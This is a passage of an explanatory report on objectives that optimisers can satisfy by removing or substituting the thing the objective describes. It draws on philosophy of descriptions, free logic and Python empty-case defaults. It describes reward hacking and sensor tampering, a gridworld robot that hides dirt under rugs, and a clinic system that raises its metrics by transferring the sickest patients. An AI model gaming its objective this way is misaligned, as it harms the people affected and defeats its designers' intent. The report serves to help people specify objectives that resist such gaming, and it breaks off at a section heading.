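# Objectives that can be met by removing the thing they describe

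## The question, and one example to test it on

People often state what they want by describing a thing: the vase on the table, the failing test, the people who suffer. A machine that searches for high-scoring behaviour can sometimes do well on such a request by making sure nothing fits the description. For example, it can delete the failing test so that no test fails. Removing the thing can be a disaster, a harmless shortcut, or exactly what the person wanted, as with a stain on the carpet. Philosophers of language have spent more than a century studying phrases that describe nothing. These phrases are a practical problem for people who build AI systems, because someone has to decide what score to give when the thing described is absent.

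In this invented example, a robot must move a vase from a table to a shelf in the same room. If the robot carries the vase, it breaks with probability 0.1. The robot's only other option is to get rid of the vase, for example by dropping it down a rubbish chute that leads out of the building. This takes extra effort, which lowers the robot's score by 0.05 on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0.

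The vase can end up *intact* (whole and in the room), *broken* (in pieces on the floor of the room) or *gone* (no vase or pieces in the room). Suppose the designer is choosing between two ways to state the robot's objective.

| Outcome | "There is no broken vase in the room" | "There is an unbroken vase in the room" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | met | met |
| Broken | not met | not met |
| Gone | met | not met |

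The two wordings differ only in the last row, so a designer who only ever watched the robot carry vases would never see a difference between them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way, because its reward covers only the box. The problem in this report's example is different, because the objective describes the vase itself. The paper also discusses a case closer to ours. One idea for making robots cautious is to penalise *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely an agent's possible actions control what happens next. The paper points out that such a penalty could give a robot reason to destroy a vase now so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

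### Objectives, optimisers and descriptions

An *objective* is the rule that gives an outcome a score or a pass. It may be a reward function in a training program, a software test, a logical formula or an instruction in plain English.

An *optimiser* is any process that searches for behaviour that scores high on an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms qualify, and so do learning algorithms, which search through the possible settings of a neural network. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not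 optimisers either, because they were optimised by training but do no such search themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues need that distinction because they want to know what goal, if any, a trained network pursues. It matters less for the question about removal. If the robot happened to use the chute during training and its score went up, it will tend to throw vases away afterward, whether or not anything inside it resembles a plan. So here the word covers trained agents as well as planners, training runs and evolutionary searches.

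A *definite description* is a phrase of the form "the F", such as "the vase in the room". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), possessives are plausibly definite descriptions too, with "my father" standing for "the father of me". By that reasoning, "the user's files" in an instruction is also a description.

The *referent* of a description is the thing it picks out, if there is one. Russell (1905) held in *On Denoting* that a phrase counts as a description because of its form alone, so "the present King of France" is a description even though France has no king. In his later lectures on logical atomism, he also counted "the inhabitant of London" as a definite description, although it has no referent because London has many inhabitants. Both descriptions are *empty* in the sense that matters for an objective, because neither picks out a single thing.

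### What "the vase is unbroken" commits its author to

On Russell's analysis, anyone who asserts a sentence of the form "the F is G" makes three claims at once:

- there is at least one F;
- there is at most one F;
- whatever is F is G.

Logicians write the whole as

$$\exists x\,(Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \rightarrow x = y) \land Gx)$$

In words, some x is F, anything that is F is that same x, and x is G. Russell explained this again in *Descriptions*, a chapter of his *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919), using the author of the novel *Waverley* as an example. "The author of *Waverley* was Scotch" means that at least one person wrote *Waverley*, at most one person did, and whoever wrote it was Scotch. The three claims together are equivalent to the original sentence, but no two of them are.

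If F is "vase in the room" and G is "unbroken", the sentence can be false in three ways. If the robot drops and breaks the vase, the claim that it is unbroken is false. If the vase goes down the chute, the claim that there is a vase in the room is false. If the robot carries in a second vase, the claim that there is at most one is false, even though nothing has happened to the original. An optimiser can therefore stop a definite description from picking out exactly one thing by adding things as well as by removing them.

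For Russell, a plain sentence about "the F" is false whenever nothing fits the description. (The word "not" complicates this, as discussed in "Which object is meant, and at what moment".) So "the vase in the room is unbroken" is false when the vase is gone. "There is an unbroken vase in the room" is also false then, because it still claims that such a vase exists, though not that there is only one.

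Russell treated sentences with "no" as conditionals. On his reading, "There is no broken vase in the room" means that if anything is a vase in the room, it is not broken. The sentence does not claim that any vase exists, so a room without vases cannot contain a counterexample, which explains the last row of the table.

Not everyone accepts the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more than a century of heated debate, in which some philosophers and linguists treat "the F" as an expression that simply refers to something, much as a name does. Someone writing an objective can use Russell's three claims without taking a side. The claims separate the demand that a thing exist from the demand that it be in good condition, so the writer can check which of them an objective contains.

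### Fooling the sensor, and chasing the wrong measure

A robot that sends the vase down the chute has changed the room, but it could instead have hung a cloth over the camera that reports on the vase. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call interference like covering the camera *RF-input tampering*, where RF stands for reward function. The agent changes how the relevant features of the world relate to the information that reaches the reward function, beyond what the designer allowed for. In one of their gridworlds, the agent earns reward for diamonds it observes in a goal area, and it can pick up fake diamonds, which work like pictures taped to the camera lens.

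If the reward function were computed from the true state of the grid, the pictures would earn nothing. The same improvement would not solve the vase problem, because a flawless sensor would correctly report that the room contains no broken vase. Everitt and colleagues say that not all gaming is tampering, because if a reward function assigns too much reward to some state of the world, an agent can collect it by entering that state and leaving the sensor alone.

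Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The robot can cover dirt with a rug, or pick up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells where it detects no dirt. Covering a patch raises this reward by one, but the sensor's reading is wrong because the dirt is still there. Picking up a patch also raises the reward by one, and the reading is right because the cell is clean, but the job is not done if the robot then wanders around with the dirt instead of taking it to the bin.

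Osei trained a standard deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action, on that sensor reward for 500 episodes. The robot laid two rugs, delivered nothing to the bin and scored 23 out of a possible 24. Osei then trained a second robot with a penalty for each rug and for ending an episode with dirt still in hand. It laid no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but the paper records one penalised event in the second robot's final run. Since the robot laid no rugs, it must have ended the run still carrying a patch of dirt, so the gaming had not entirely stopped. Half of every training batch for the second robot also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. The experiment shows that a learner can find these routes, but it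 gives little evidence of how often, because it used one fixed layout and reported one final run for each robot.

The line between tampering and removal depends on the exact wording of the objective. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) illustrates this with an AI that fakes the appearance of a diamond in a vault. If the written reward is for the appearance of a diamond, the AI has gamed the specification. If the written reward is for a diamond, the same act corrupts the inputs a computer uses to work out the reward. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its eyes. If the objective is about "the mess the robot sees", closing its eyes does remove what the objective describes. The two vase objectives are about the room, not a picture of it, so putting a cloth over the camera doesn't affect whether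 the outcome meets them.

An objective can also fail because it measures something that is only correlated with the aim. Cleaning an office normally uses bleach, but Amodei and colleagues warn that if the cleaning robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour it down the drain.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this into a definition. It starts from a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour the designer has in mind. A measure is a proxy for the true reward if the two are positively correlated across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally, but the correlation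 breaks down once a learning algorithm optimises speed.

In the settings that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines, hard optimisation of a proxy stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between the proxy and the true goal falls towards zero and the optimisation becomes useless. If they become more common still, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

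Getting rid of the vase fits Laidlaw and colleagues' broad definition of a proxy failure surprisingly well. Suppose the designer wants an unbroken vase and writes "no broken vase", and the base policy is to carry the vase carefully. Under that policy the vase ends up intact or broken, never gone, so the two wordings always agree and their correlation is exactly 1. If the robot switches to the chute, it earns nothing by the designer's real standard.

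The fault in the vase objectives differs from the bleach example in how it arises and how a designer could catch it. These objectives return only "met" or "not met", so extreme values play no part. No amount of data about careful carrying would have revealed the fault, but a designer can find it by checking what the objective returns when the vase is gone, without waiting for a correlation to break down under pressure.

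### Three facts that decide the matter

Whether an optimiser will get rid of the thing its objective describes turns on three facts:

1. what the objective returns when the description is empty;
2. whether the optimiser can make the description empty;
3. whether doing so scores better than the intended behaviour, once effort and risk are counted in.

In a similar test for tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises the reward it observes. Their test covers ability and advantage. The returned value should be considered separately because it is the part that whoever writes the objective specifies, often without noticing.

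Ability has to include finding the trick. In Osei's grid, a robot standing on dirt can cover it with one action, which random exploration finds early. Proper disposal takes a chain of steps (reach the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin, let go) that random exploration seldom completes. A planner with an accurate map of the building would find the chute at once, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to come across it by chance. Evolutionary searches also find tricks by chance, and one passed a test for sorted lists with a program that returned an empty list (see "What evolved programs and trained models have done").

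The vase example assumes that the robot has a chute. Whether using it raises the robot's score depends on how the effort of 0.05 compares with the 0.1 risk of breakage, and on what the objective returns when the vase is gone. The calculation is in "Choosing what absence is worth". Knowing all three facts would let us predict what the optimiser does, but whether to call the result a failure depends on what the person wanted. The later sections cover the three facts in order, starting with the value an objective returns when nothing fits its description, and discuss what the person wanted before assigning a value to absence.

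## What an objective returns when nothing fits its description

Once the vase has gone down the chute, the phrase "the vase in the room" refers to nothing. The program that scores the robot can then return a fail, stop with an error, record a missing value or fall back on a default. Philosophers and logicians have defended a counterpart of each option, and their arguments also bear on the programmer's choice.

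### False, or neither true nor false

On Russell's theory, "the vase in the room is unbroken" is false when the vase is gone. Russell thought it a great advantage that his theory makes every such statement about the present King of France false. *On Describing* (Schoubye, 2011) explains that the theory is appealing because it gives these sentences an ordinary truth value without supposing a non-existent king for them to be about. It also keeps the law of excluded middle, the rule that either a claim or its denial is true.

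An evaluator that follows Russell gives the robot a failing score when the vase is missing, the same score it gives when the vase is broken. The robot therefore can't raise its score by getting rid of the vase, but getting rid of a broken one doesn't lower its score either.

The German logician Gottlob Frege took a different view in 1892. The sentence "Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep" has a meaning, but Frege held that it is neither true nor false if Odysseus never existed. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson made the same point against Russell in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on descriptions illustrates his view with the example of someone who looks into an empty desk drawer that nobody else can see into and announces "that is a fine green one".

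As Cohen (2008) explains Strawson's reasoning, the speaker first uses "the king of France" to identify somebody and then attributes baldness to him. If there is no king, the first step fails, so the speaker never makes an attribution that could be false. On this account, the sentence *presupposes* that there is a king, meaning that the speaker takes his existence for granted instead of asserting it.

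An evaluator built on Strawson's view raises an error or records a missing value when there is no vase. A designer reading the robot's results can then tell runs that broke the vase from runs that lost it, whereas Russell's view would mark both as "false".

Russell replied in 1957 with a story about a country that bars from public office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. An atheist could use Strawson's theory to qualify for office by saying that he does not consider it false, because there is no such ruler. Russell thought such a man would seem "a somewhat shifty character", and concluded that the sentence is false after all.

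The law in the story has a loophole, whatever we conclude from the story about English. It rejects only people who consider it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise, so anyone who considers the claim neither true nor false gets in. If the law instead admitted only people who consider the claim *true*, it would keep the atheist out on either theory. Similarly, when an evaluator returns a missing value, the robot benefits only if the next piece of code checks for the absence of a fail rather than for a pass.

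Ordinary judgement does not settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects pairs of similar sentences that people judge differently. For example, people hesitate over "The present king of France read *Anna Karenina*", but tend to call "The present king of France wrote *Anna Karenina*" false. Kai von Fintel and Stephen Yablo suggest that people provisionally assume that the king exists, then check whether the sentence conflicts with their other beliefs. The second sentence does, because they already believe that Tolstoy wrote the novel.

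Schoubye objects that judgements can flip without any change to the sentence. "The present king of France is sitting in a chair" sounds merely odd by itself, but it sounds false if someone has just said that all the royalty at a party are standing. He attributes this pattern to whether the speaker seems to be cooperating with the conversation, and argues that descriptions presuppose existence after all. If people who grade a robot's work share these intuitions, their verdict on a missing vase may depend on what they have just been discussing. A designer who gives graders an English sentence should therefore specify separately what to do when the vase isn't there.

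### Supplying a stand-in

Frege's other idea, for formal languages, was to let an empty description denote an object chosen in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) gives a version by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which "the F" denotes the one F if there is exactly one and otherwise denotes a fixed object, written \*. Under this rule, "the vase" denotes \* both in a room with no vase and in a room with two.

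Every description now denotes something, so ordinary logic works unchanged. But sentences about missing things become sentences about \*. If \* is the sofa, "the vase in the room is unbroken" is true whenever the room has no vase and the sofa is unbroken. All empty descriptions also denote the same object, so "the vase in the room is the present king of France" is true when the room has no vase.

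Programmers often use stand-ins for missing values. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in Functions*, `getattr` looks up a named attribute of an object. If the attribute doesn't exist, the function returns a default if the programmer supplied one and raises an error otherwise. This optional default therefore determines whether the function behaves like Frege's device or as Strawson's theory suggests. Suppose that a programmer looks up the room's vase this way and supplies a blank vase record as the default to prevent crashes. If "broken" is initially set to "no" in that record, sending the vase down the chute earns the full score.

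In 1934 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Paul Bernays proposed a stricter rule, which allows the phrase "the F" only after someone has proved that exactly one thing is F. The rule works well for "the smallest prime number" but helps little with the vase, because nobody can prove when writing the objective that there will still be a vase after the robot has finished.

### Logics with names for nothing

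Standard logic requires every name to denote something. *Free logics* drop that requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them into three families by how they treat simple predications, such as "the vase is broken", when the name or description in them is empty:

- *negative* free logics make all of them false;
- *positive* free logics make some of them true, at the very least "the vase is the vase";
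- *neutral* free logics give them a third value that is neither true nor false.

Negative free logic is close to Russell's theory and has a precedent in Aristotle, who held that if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false. Its weakness, which matters a good deal to programmers, is that the truth of a sentence with an empty name can depend on which terms the logic treats as basic. Suppose "adult" is a basic term in a logic about people, and "minor" is short for "not an adult". If Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is an adult" is false, so "Socrates is a minor" is true. If "minor" is the basic term instead, and "adult" is short for "not a minor", the two answers swap.

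The same thing can happen with the vase. Suppose a program stores a single property called `broken`, returns "no" for every stored property of a missing object, and works out "unbroken" as "not broken". A missing vase then counts as unbroken. If the program stored `unbroken` instead, the missing vase would count as broken. A programmer may choose between these names for reasons of style, and that choice would determine whether sending the vase down the chute meets the objective.

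A positive free logic avoids this problem but needs a convention for every predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry uses the example of "1/0", an expression that denotes no number. "1/0 = 1/0" is automatically true, but the entry finds no principled way to decide whether "1/0 > 1/0" is true as well. It remarks that any consistent convention will do, which makes choosing one an unnecessary chore. The choice matters when an optimiser is involved, because a convention that favours missing things gives the optimiser an incentive to remove things.

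One common way to build a positive free logic uses two collections, one of things that exist and one of things that don't, and lets things in either collection have properties. A program does something similar if it keeps a record for each vase after the vase is gone. If the evaluator reads the vase's last known condition from that record, a robot can meet the objective by sending the vase down the chute while it is still in good shape. Negative free logic has no such record. Whatever holds of one missing thing provably holds of every other, so there is no way in the logic to distinguish a vase the robot threw away from one that never arrived.

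A neutral logic also needs a rule for compound sentences. Consider "either the vase is unbroken or the room is tidy", when the vase is gone and the room is tidy. Under the *weak* rules associated with the logician Stephen Kleene, the whole sentence has no truth value if one part has none. Under his *strong* rules, the sentence is true because "or" needs only one true part. An objective with several parts also needs either a weak or a strong rule. Under a strong rule, a robot could lose the vase and still pass by tidying the room.

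All three families have a separate way to state that a thing exists, and that statement is always true or false, even in a neutral logic. A program can do the same by checking that there is a vase before checking its condition.

### What software does with nothing

Often nobody chooses a value for the empty case, because the programming language already has one. Python's `all` function checks whether every item in a list passes some condition. The Python documentation gives equivalent code that goes through the items, returning `False` at the first one that fails and `True` if it reaches the end. An empty list has no item to stop at, so `all([])` is `True`. The `any` function needs at least one item that passes, so `any([])` is `False`.

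D'Aprano (2013), in *Built In Functions*, recommends using `all` to check that every number in a list is greater than zero before a function begins its calculation. D'Aprano adds that one could instead use `any` to look for a number that is zero or less. Given an empty list, `all` returns `True` and `any` returns `False`, so neither check stops the calculation. Similarly, a check that every test in a suite has passed will succeed if someone has deleted all the tests.

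These conventions have good mathematical reasons. If a list is split in two, `all` should be true for the whole list exactly when it is true for both parts. When one part is empty, that only works if `all([])` is `True`. Likewise, adding an empty group to another group should leave the total unchanged, so the sum of an empty list has to be 0. mathspp's *The default values* lists what several functions return for an empty list, including 1 for a product. Python's `max` raises an error instead.

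*max(), sum(), next()*, a discussion among Python users, explains why `max`, unlike `sum`, raises an error when given an empty group. If every member of group A is also in group B, the largest member of A should be no larger than the largest of B. The maximum of an empty group would then have to be smaller than everything else, and Python has no such value for every type of item. But mathspp calls `max` "broken" for raising an error when mathematics does offer a suitable value. Since Python 3.4, according to AlgoMaster, programmers have been able to give `max` and `min` a default value to return instead.

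A mean over an empty group is 0 divided by 0. Plain Python raises an error for that division, but numerical libraries such as NumPy usually return *NaN* ("not a number") and continue. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so NaN is neither less than 5 nor greater than or equal to 5. A program that fails the robot "if the mean is less than 5" will therefore pass it when the mean is NaN, while a program that passes the robot only "if the mean is at least 5" will fail it.

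### When a training loop hides the error

Returning an error seems safest because it alerts someone that the vase is missing, but in a training run it may not. The run scores thousands of attempts, and a programmer who doesn't want one bad attempt to stop it may write code that catches the error and records a default score, often 0.

Whether 0 is a good score depends on the scale. Suppose the robot loses a point for each crack in the vase. Its first three attempts score −1, −2 and −3. In the fourth, the vase is missing, so the evaluator crashes and the training loop records 0. Many learning algorithms compare each attempt's score with the batch average, then make above-average behaviour more likely and below-average behaviour less likely. The average here is −1.5. The attempt that lost the vase scored 1.5 above that, so its behaviour is reinforced the most.

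Suppose instead that the robot earns a point for each part of the vase that survives, and its scores are 1, 2, 3 and the same default of 0 for losing the vase. The average is 1.5, so losing the vase scores 1.5 below average. With the same line of error-handling code, the robot learns to lose vases in the first case and to keep them in the second.

Leaving a NaN alone is not much better. One NaN makes the batch average NaN, along with every comparison to that average, and an update based on those comparisons can ruin the network's settings. The programmer therefore has good reason to catch the NaN, but still has to decide what to replace it with.

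The loop could also discard attempts that have no score. The update then neither encourages nor discourages losing the vase, but the reported results can be misleading. If the robot loses the vase only on attempts that were going badly, discarding those attempts raises the reported average. For example, three attempts with cracks scored at −1, −2 and −3 have an average of −2. If the vase goes missing on the third attempt, the average of the other two is −1.5, though the robot has not become any more careful.

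### Removing some of a group

That last problem arises because an average describes a group, and a group can lose some members without becoming empty. Objectives often describe groups, such as "the failing tests", "the user's files" or "the people who suffer".

The philosopher Richard Sharvy extended Russell's analysis to plurals in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, "the Fs are G" becomes

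$$\exists x\,(Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \rightarrow y \leq x) \land Gx)$$

where $y \leq x$ means that $y$ is part of $x$. So "the dogs" denotes all the dogs taken together, and "the dogs are barking" still claims that there are some. On this analysis "the tests pass" is false if there are no tests. "Every test passes" is true, because in modern logic a claim about every F needs only the absence of a counterexample. A programmer who is told that the tests must pass, and who writes `all`, has replaced the stricter claim with the looser one.

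Suppose a clinic cares for five patients, whose health scores out of 10 are 9, 8, 8, 3 and 2. The system that manages the clinic can improve patients' health, but it can also transfer patients elsewhere, which removes them from the clinic's figures. Here is how several measures change if it transfers the two sickest patients, and then if it transfers everyone, assuming nobody's health changes.

| Measure | All five patients | Two sickest gone | Everyone gone |
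|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6 | 8.33 | 0/0 (error or NaN) |
| Share scoring above 5 | 3/5 | 1 | 0/0 (error or NaN) |
| Number scoring below 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of scores | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 8 | error |
| Highest score | 9 | 9 | error |
| "Every patient scores above 5" | not met | met | met |

The mean rises whenever the departing patient is below it. If $n$ patients have a mean of $m$ and one who scores $x$ leaves, the mean changes by

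$$\frac{nm - x}{n-1} - m = \frac{m - x}{n - 1}$$

When the patient who scores 2 leaves, the mean rises by (6 − 2)/4 = 1, to 7. When the patient who scores 3 leaves, it rises by (7 − 3)/3, to 8.33. The patients who score 8 are now below average, so transferring them raises the mean to 8.5 and then to 9, with one healthy patient left. Giving an empty clinic a score of 0 doesn't prevent this, because the clinic never becomes empty.

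The share above 5 stops rising sooner, reaching 1 once the two sickest patients have gone. The number below 5 reaches 0 at the same moment and stays there even if the clinic closes. An instruction to minimise the number of people who suffer has the same form, so a system gets the same credit whether a person recovers or is no longer there to be counted.

The sum is the only measure in the table that gets worse when the two sickest patients leave. Removing a patient who scores $x$ changes the sum by $-x$, so the sum falls only if $x$ is positive, which depends on where zero is on the scale. If the clinic subtracts 5 from every score, so that 0 means middling health, the scores become 4, 3, 3, −2 and −3. Their sum is 5, and transferring the two sickest patients doubles it to 10.

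Subtracting 5 looks harmless, because it leaves the order of the patients and the gaps between them as they were. While the clinic has the same five patients it really is harmless, since every possible sum falls by 25 and the best treatment plan stays the best. When the system can change the number of patients, $n$, the constant matters. Subtracting $c$ from each score turns the sum into

$$\sum_i (x_i - c) = \sum_i x_i - nc$$

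so every patient now costs the system $c$ points just by being there.

When every score is positive, removing a patient lowers the sum if nothing else changes, but a removal can also affect the other patients' scores. Transferring only the sickest patient subtracts 2 points on the original scale, yet the sum still rises if the transfer frees enough staff time to raise the other four patients' scores by more than 2 points in total. The system can also raise the sum by admitting people who score just above 0, even if this lowers the average.

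The table below covers the forms of objective in this section, assuming that higher scores are better and that removing a thing doesn't change the score of anything else.

| Form of objective | Value when the description is empty | Can removal raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| "The F is G", on Russell's analysis | Not met | No, if there was only one F to begin with |
| "The F is G", with an error or missing value for no F | Error or missing value | Depends on what later code does with it |
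| "The F is G", with a stand-in for a missing F | Whatever the stand-in earns | Yes, if the stand-in does better than the F |
| "There is an F that is G" | Not met | No |
| "Every F is G" | Met | Yes, by removing each F that isn't G |
| "No F is G" | Met | Yes, by removing each F that is G |
| As few bad Fs as possible | 0, the best possible count | Yes, by removing bad Fs |
| Share of Fs that are good | 0/0: error or NaN | Yes, by removing bad Fs while a good one remains |
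| Mean score of the Fs | 0/0: error or NaN | Yes, by removing Fs that score below the mean |
| Lowest score among the Fs | Error, unless the programmer sets a default | Yes, by removing the lowest |
| Highest score among the Fs | Error, unless the programmer sets a default | Only by removing every F, if the default is higher |
| Sum of the Fs' scores | 0 | Only if some F has a negative score |

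## Which object is meant, and at what moment

Suppose the robot drops the vase, throws the pieces down the chute and fetches another vase from the next room. Whether "the vase in the room" is now broken depends on whether the phrase still means the original vase. A goal such as "the vase is not broken" also has several readings because English leaves open how the description combines with "not". A robot that fails on one reading may pass on another.

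### Inside or outside "not"

In logic, the *scope* of a word such as "not" is the part of the sentence it governs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The present king of France does not exist". If "not" governs the whole sentence, the sentence means that there isn't exactly one present king of France, which is true. If the description falls outside the scope of "not", the sentence means that there is a present king of France and he doesn't exist, which is false because there is no such person.

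Let $Vx$ mean that $x$ is a vase in the room and $Bx$ that $x$ is broken, where a vase in pieces on the floor still counts as a vase. With the description outside "not", "the vase is not broken" becomes

$$\exists x\,(Vx \land \forall y\,(Vy \rightarrow x = y) \land \neg Bx)$$

To pass, the robot must leave exactly one vase in the room, and that vase must be unbroken. With the description inside "not", the sentence becomes

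$$\neg\exists x\,(Vx \land \forall y\,(Vy \rightarrow x = y) \land Bx)$$

This condition fails only if the room contains exactly one vase and that vase is broken. If the vase goes down the chute, the room has no vase, so the robot passes.

Schoubye (2013), in *Ghosts, Murderers, and the Semantics of Descriptions*, restates Russell's analysis by counting: "the F is G" is true if exactly one thing is F and at least one thing is both F and G. Suppose the evaluator finds $n$ vases in the room, of which $b$ are broken. The robot then passes under these conditions:

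- description outside "not": $n = 1$ and $b = 0$;
- description inside "not": $n \neq 1$ or $b = 0$;
- "there is no broken vase in the room": $b = 0$.

With the description inside "not", the robot can also pass by *adding* a vase. If it drops the original, then $n = 1$ and $b = 1$, and it fails. If it then brings in a vase from the hallway, $n = 2$ and it passes, even though the pieces are still on the floor. It passes even if the second vase is broken too. Adding a vase doesn't satisfy "there is no broken vase in the room", because the pieces of the original keep $b$ at 1 or more.

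A programmer can easily put the description inside "not" by accident. Suppose a function returns `True` if it finds exactly one vase and that vase is broken. This works well as a breakage alarm, but if the programmer puts `not` in front of it to make a goal, the robot meets the goal whenever the function returns `False`, including when there are no vases or several.

*Definite Descriptions and Hybrid Tense Logic* (Indrzejczak and Zawidzki, 2024) compares "it is not the case that the king is bald" with "the king is not bald" at five moments in an imaginary France. At one moment there is a king who isn't bald, and both sentences are true. At two moments there is no king, so the first sentence is true and the second is false. At the other two moments "the king is bald" is true, but of a different king each time.

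### At the start or at the end

A robot's objective can be ambiguous about which object it means, because the robot acts over time and the thing that fits a description at the start may not fit it at the end. Similarly, someone who asks whether the king of France is bald may mean a particular man, or may only want to know whether France has a bald king. A change of king matters only in the first case.

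The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives the example "The shortest spy was not a spy". The sentence is a contradiction if "the shortest spy" means whoever was the shortest spy at that past time, but it is very likely true if the phrase means today's shortest spy, who was once a child with no connection to espionage.

The same is true of the robot's task, which is to get the vase on the table onto the shelf. If the evaluator looks for "the vase on the table" at the end, the robot can't succeed, because a vase on the table is not on the shelf. So the evaluator has to use the description to identify the vase at the start, then check at the end whether that vase is on the shelf. "Make the failing test pass" has to be evaluated this way too, since no test can fail and pass at once.

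"The vase in the room" is more likely to mislead. If all goes well, the original vase fits that description at both moments, so the task is possible under either reading and the designer gets no warning that they need to choose between them.

There can even be more than two readings to choose from. Graff (2003), in *Desires, Scope and Tense*, finds three things that "Harry wants to meet the mayor of Kenai" might mean. Harry may want to meet a certain person, who happens to be the mayor. He may want to meet the current mayor, whoever that is. Or he may want to meet whoever is mayor by the time of the meeting. (The word "wants" brings complications of its own, which come up in "Whether removal is what the person wanted".)

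An owner who points at a vase means that particular vase. A manufacturer writing one objective for thousands of homes cannot point, so the objective has to refer to whichever vase is in the room when the robot starts work. If it refers instead to whichever vase is in the room at the end, the robot can throw away the original and meet the objective with an unbroken substitute.

Graff gets the three meanings by supposing that the sentence contains a hidden "in the future", which the description can stand inside or outside. But an infinitive such as "to meet" has no tense, and Graff calls it mysterious where the hidden phrase would come from. Graff ends up doubting the whole solution. If it is this hard to find where English settles which moment a description refers to, a designer shouldn't rely on English to settle it.

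Formal languages can make the choice visible. OMG's *Object Constraint Language*, a standard from an industry body called the Object Management Group, is for writing conditions on software, including conditions on the result of an operation. In such a condition, a property normally has its value from the end of the operation. If the writer adds `@pre`, it has its value from the start. Each `@pre` affects one property, so the writer can combine moments:

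| Expression | Which vase | Its condition when? |
|---|---|---|
| `room.vase.broken` | the one in the room at the end | at the end |
| `room.vase@pre.broken` | the one in the room at the start | at the end |
| `room.vase@pre.broken@pre` | the one in the room at the start | at the start |

Someone who cares about the original vase needs `room.vase@pre.broken`. Without the `@pre` marker, a substitute vase can meet the objective.

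### Holding on to one object

Philosophers call a claim *de re* ("about the thing") if it concerns a particular object, however we describe it, and *de dicto* ("about what is said") if it depends on the description. The standard example comes from W. V. Quine, who pointed out in 1956 that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" is ambiguous. Ralph may believe that spies exist, which is the *de dicto* reading, or he may suspect somebody in particular, which is the *de re* reading.

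In one definition from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence is de re if replacing a term in it with another term for the same object never changes whether it is true. A designer can test an objective the same way. If the vase is the only blue thing in the room at the start, the designer can replace "vase" with "blue thing" in the objective and see whether any outcome gets a different result. If the description is applied at the end, a red vase substituted for the original passes as "the vase" but not as "the blue thing", so the objective is not about one particular object. If the description is applied at the start, both wordings pick out the same object and the results don't change.

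Quine thought that de re claims about belief made no sense if we explain them by scope. In his example, Ralph knows a man called Ortcutt both as a pillar of the community and as a suspicious figure in a trench coat, without realising that they are the same man. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy seems to depend on how we refer to Ortcutt. Quine concluded that we can't sensibly say of the man himself, independently of how we refer to him, that Ralph believes he is a spy.

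Not everyone accepts that conclusion, and in any case it doesn't affect an objective about the condition of a vase at five o'clock, because the vase is either broken then or not, whatever anyone calls it. It could affect an objective about the robot's own records. If two cameras have each created an entry for the same vase, and only one entry lists it as broken, it is unclear whether "the robot's records list the vase as unbroken" is true. A designer can avoid the problem by writing the objective about the room rather than the records.

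A name also keeps referring to the same object when circumstances change. The philosopher Saul Kripke introduced the term *rigid designator* for an expression that picks out the same object in every possible situation where that object exists, and never picks out anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* also applies the idea to time. "Hesperus", a name for Venus, picks out Venus at all times. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" usually picks out Venus, but on a night when a passing comet is brighter, it picks out the comet.

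A few descriptions are rigid because the facts they rely on can't change. "The successor of 2" picks out the number 3 whatever happens. A description of a household object can stop picking out the same object, since a robot with arms can change what is on the table, what is in the room and which vase has a sticker on it.

Philosophers have also invented ways to make a description rigid. David Kaplan coined the word "dthat", which a speaker puts in front of a description to use it once, to find an object, and then talk about that object directly, whether or not it still fits the description. Others use "the actual F", meaning the thing that is F in the real world rather than an imagined one. This is less useful for a robot, because its task starts and ends in the real world. "The vase that is in the room now" is better, if the designer specifies which moment "now" refers to.

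Artale, Kontchakov and colleagues (2024) get the same effect with a rule in *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics*. They allow the referent of a term to change over time, as with "the General Chair of KR", where KR is an academic conference. To fix the referent of a term such as "KR 2024", they add a statement that whatever the term refers to at any moment, it also refers to at every later moment. A programmer does much the same by storing the vase's identity in a variable at the start and not updating it.

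### A fixed object can still disappear

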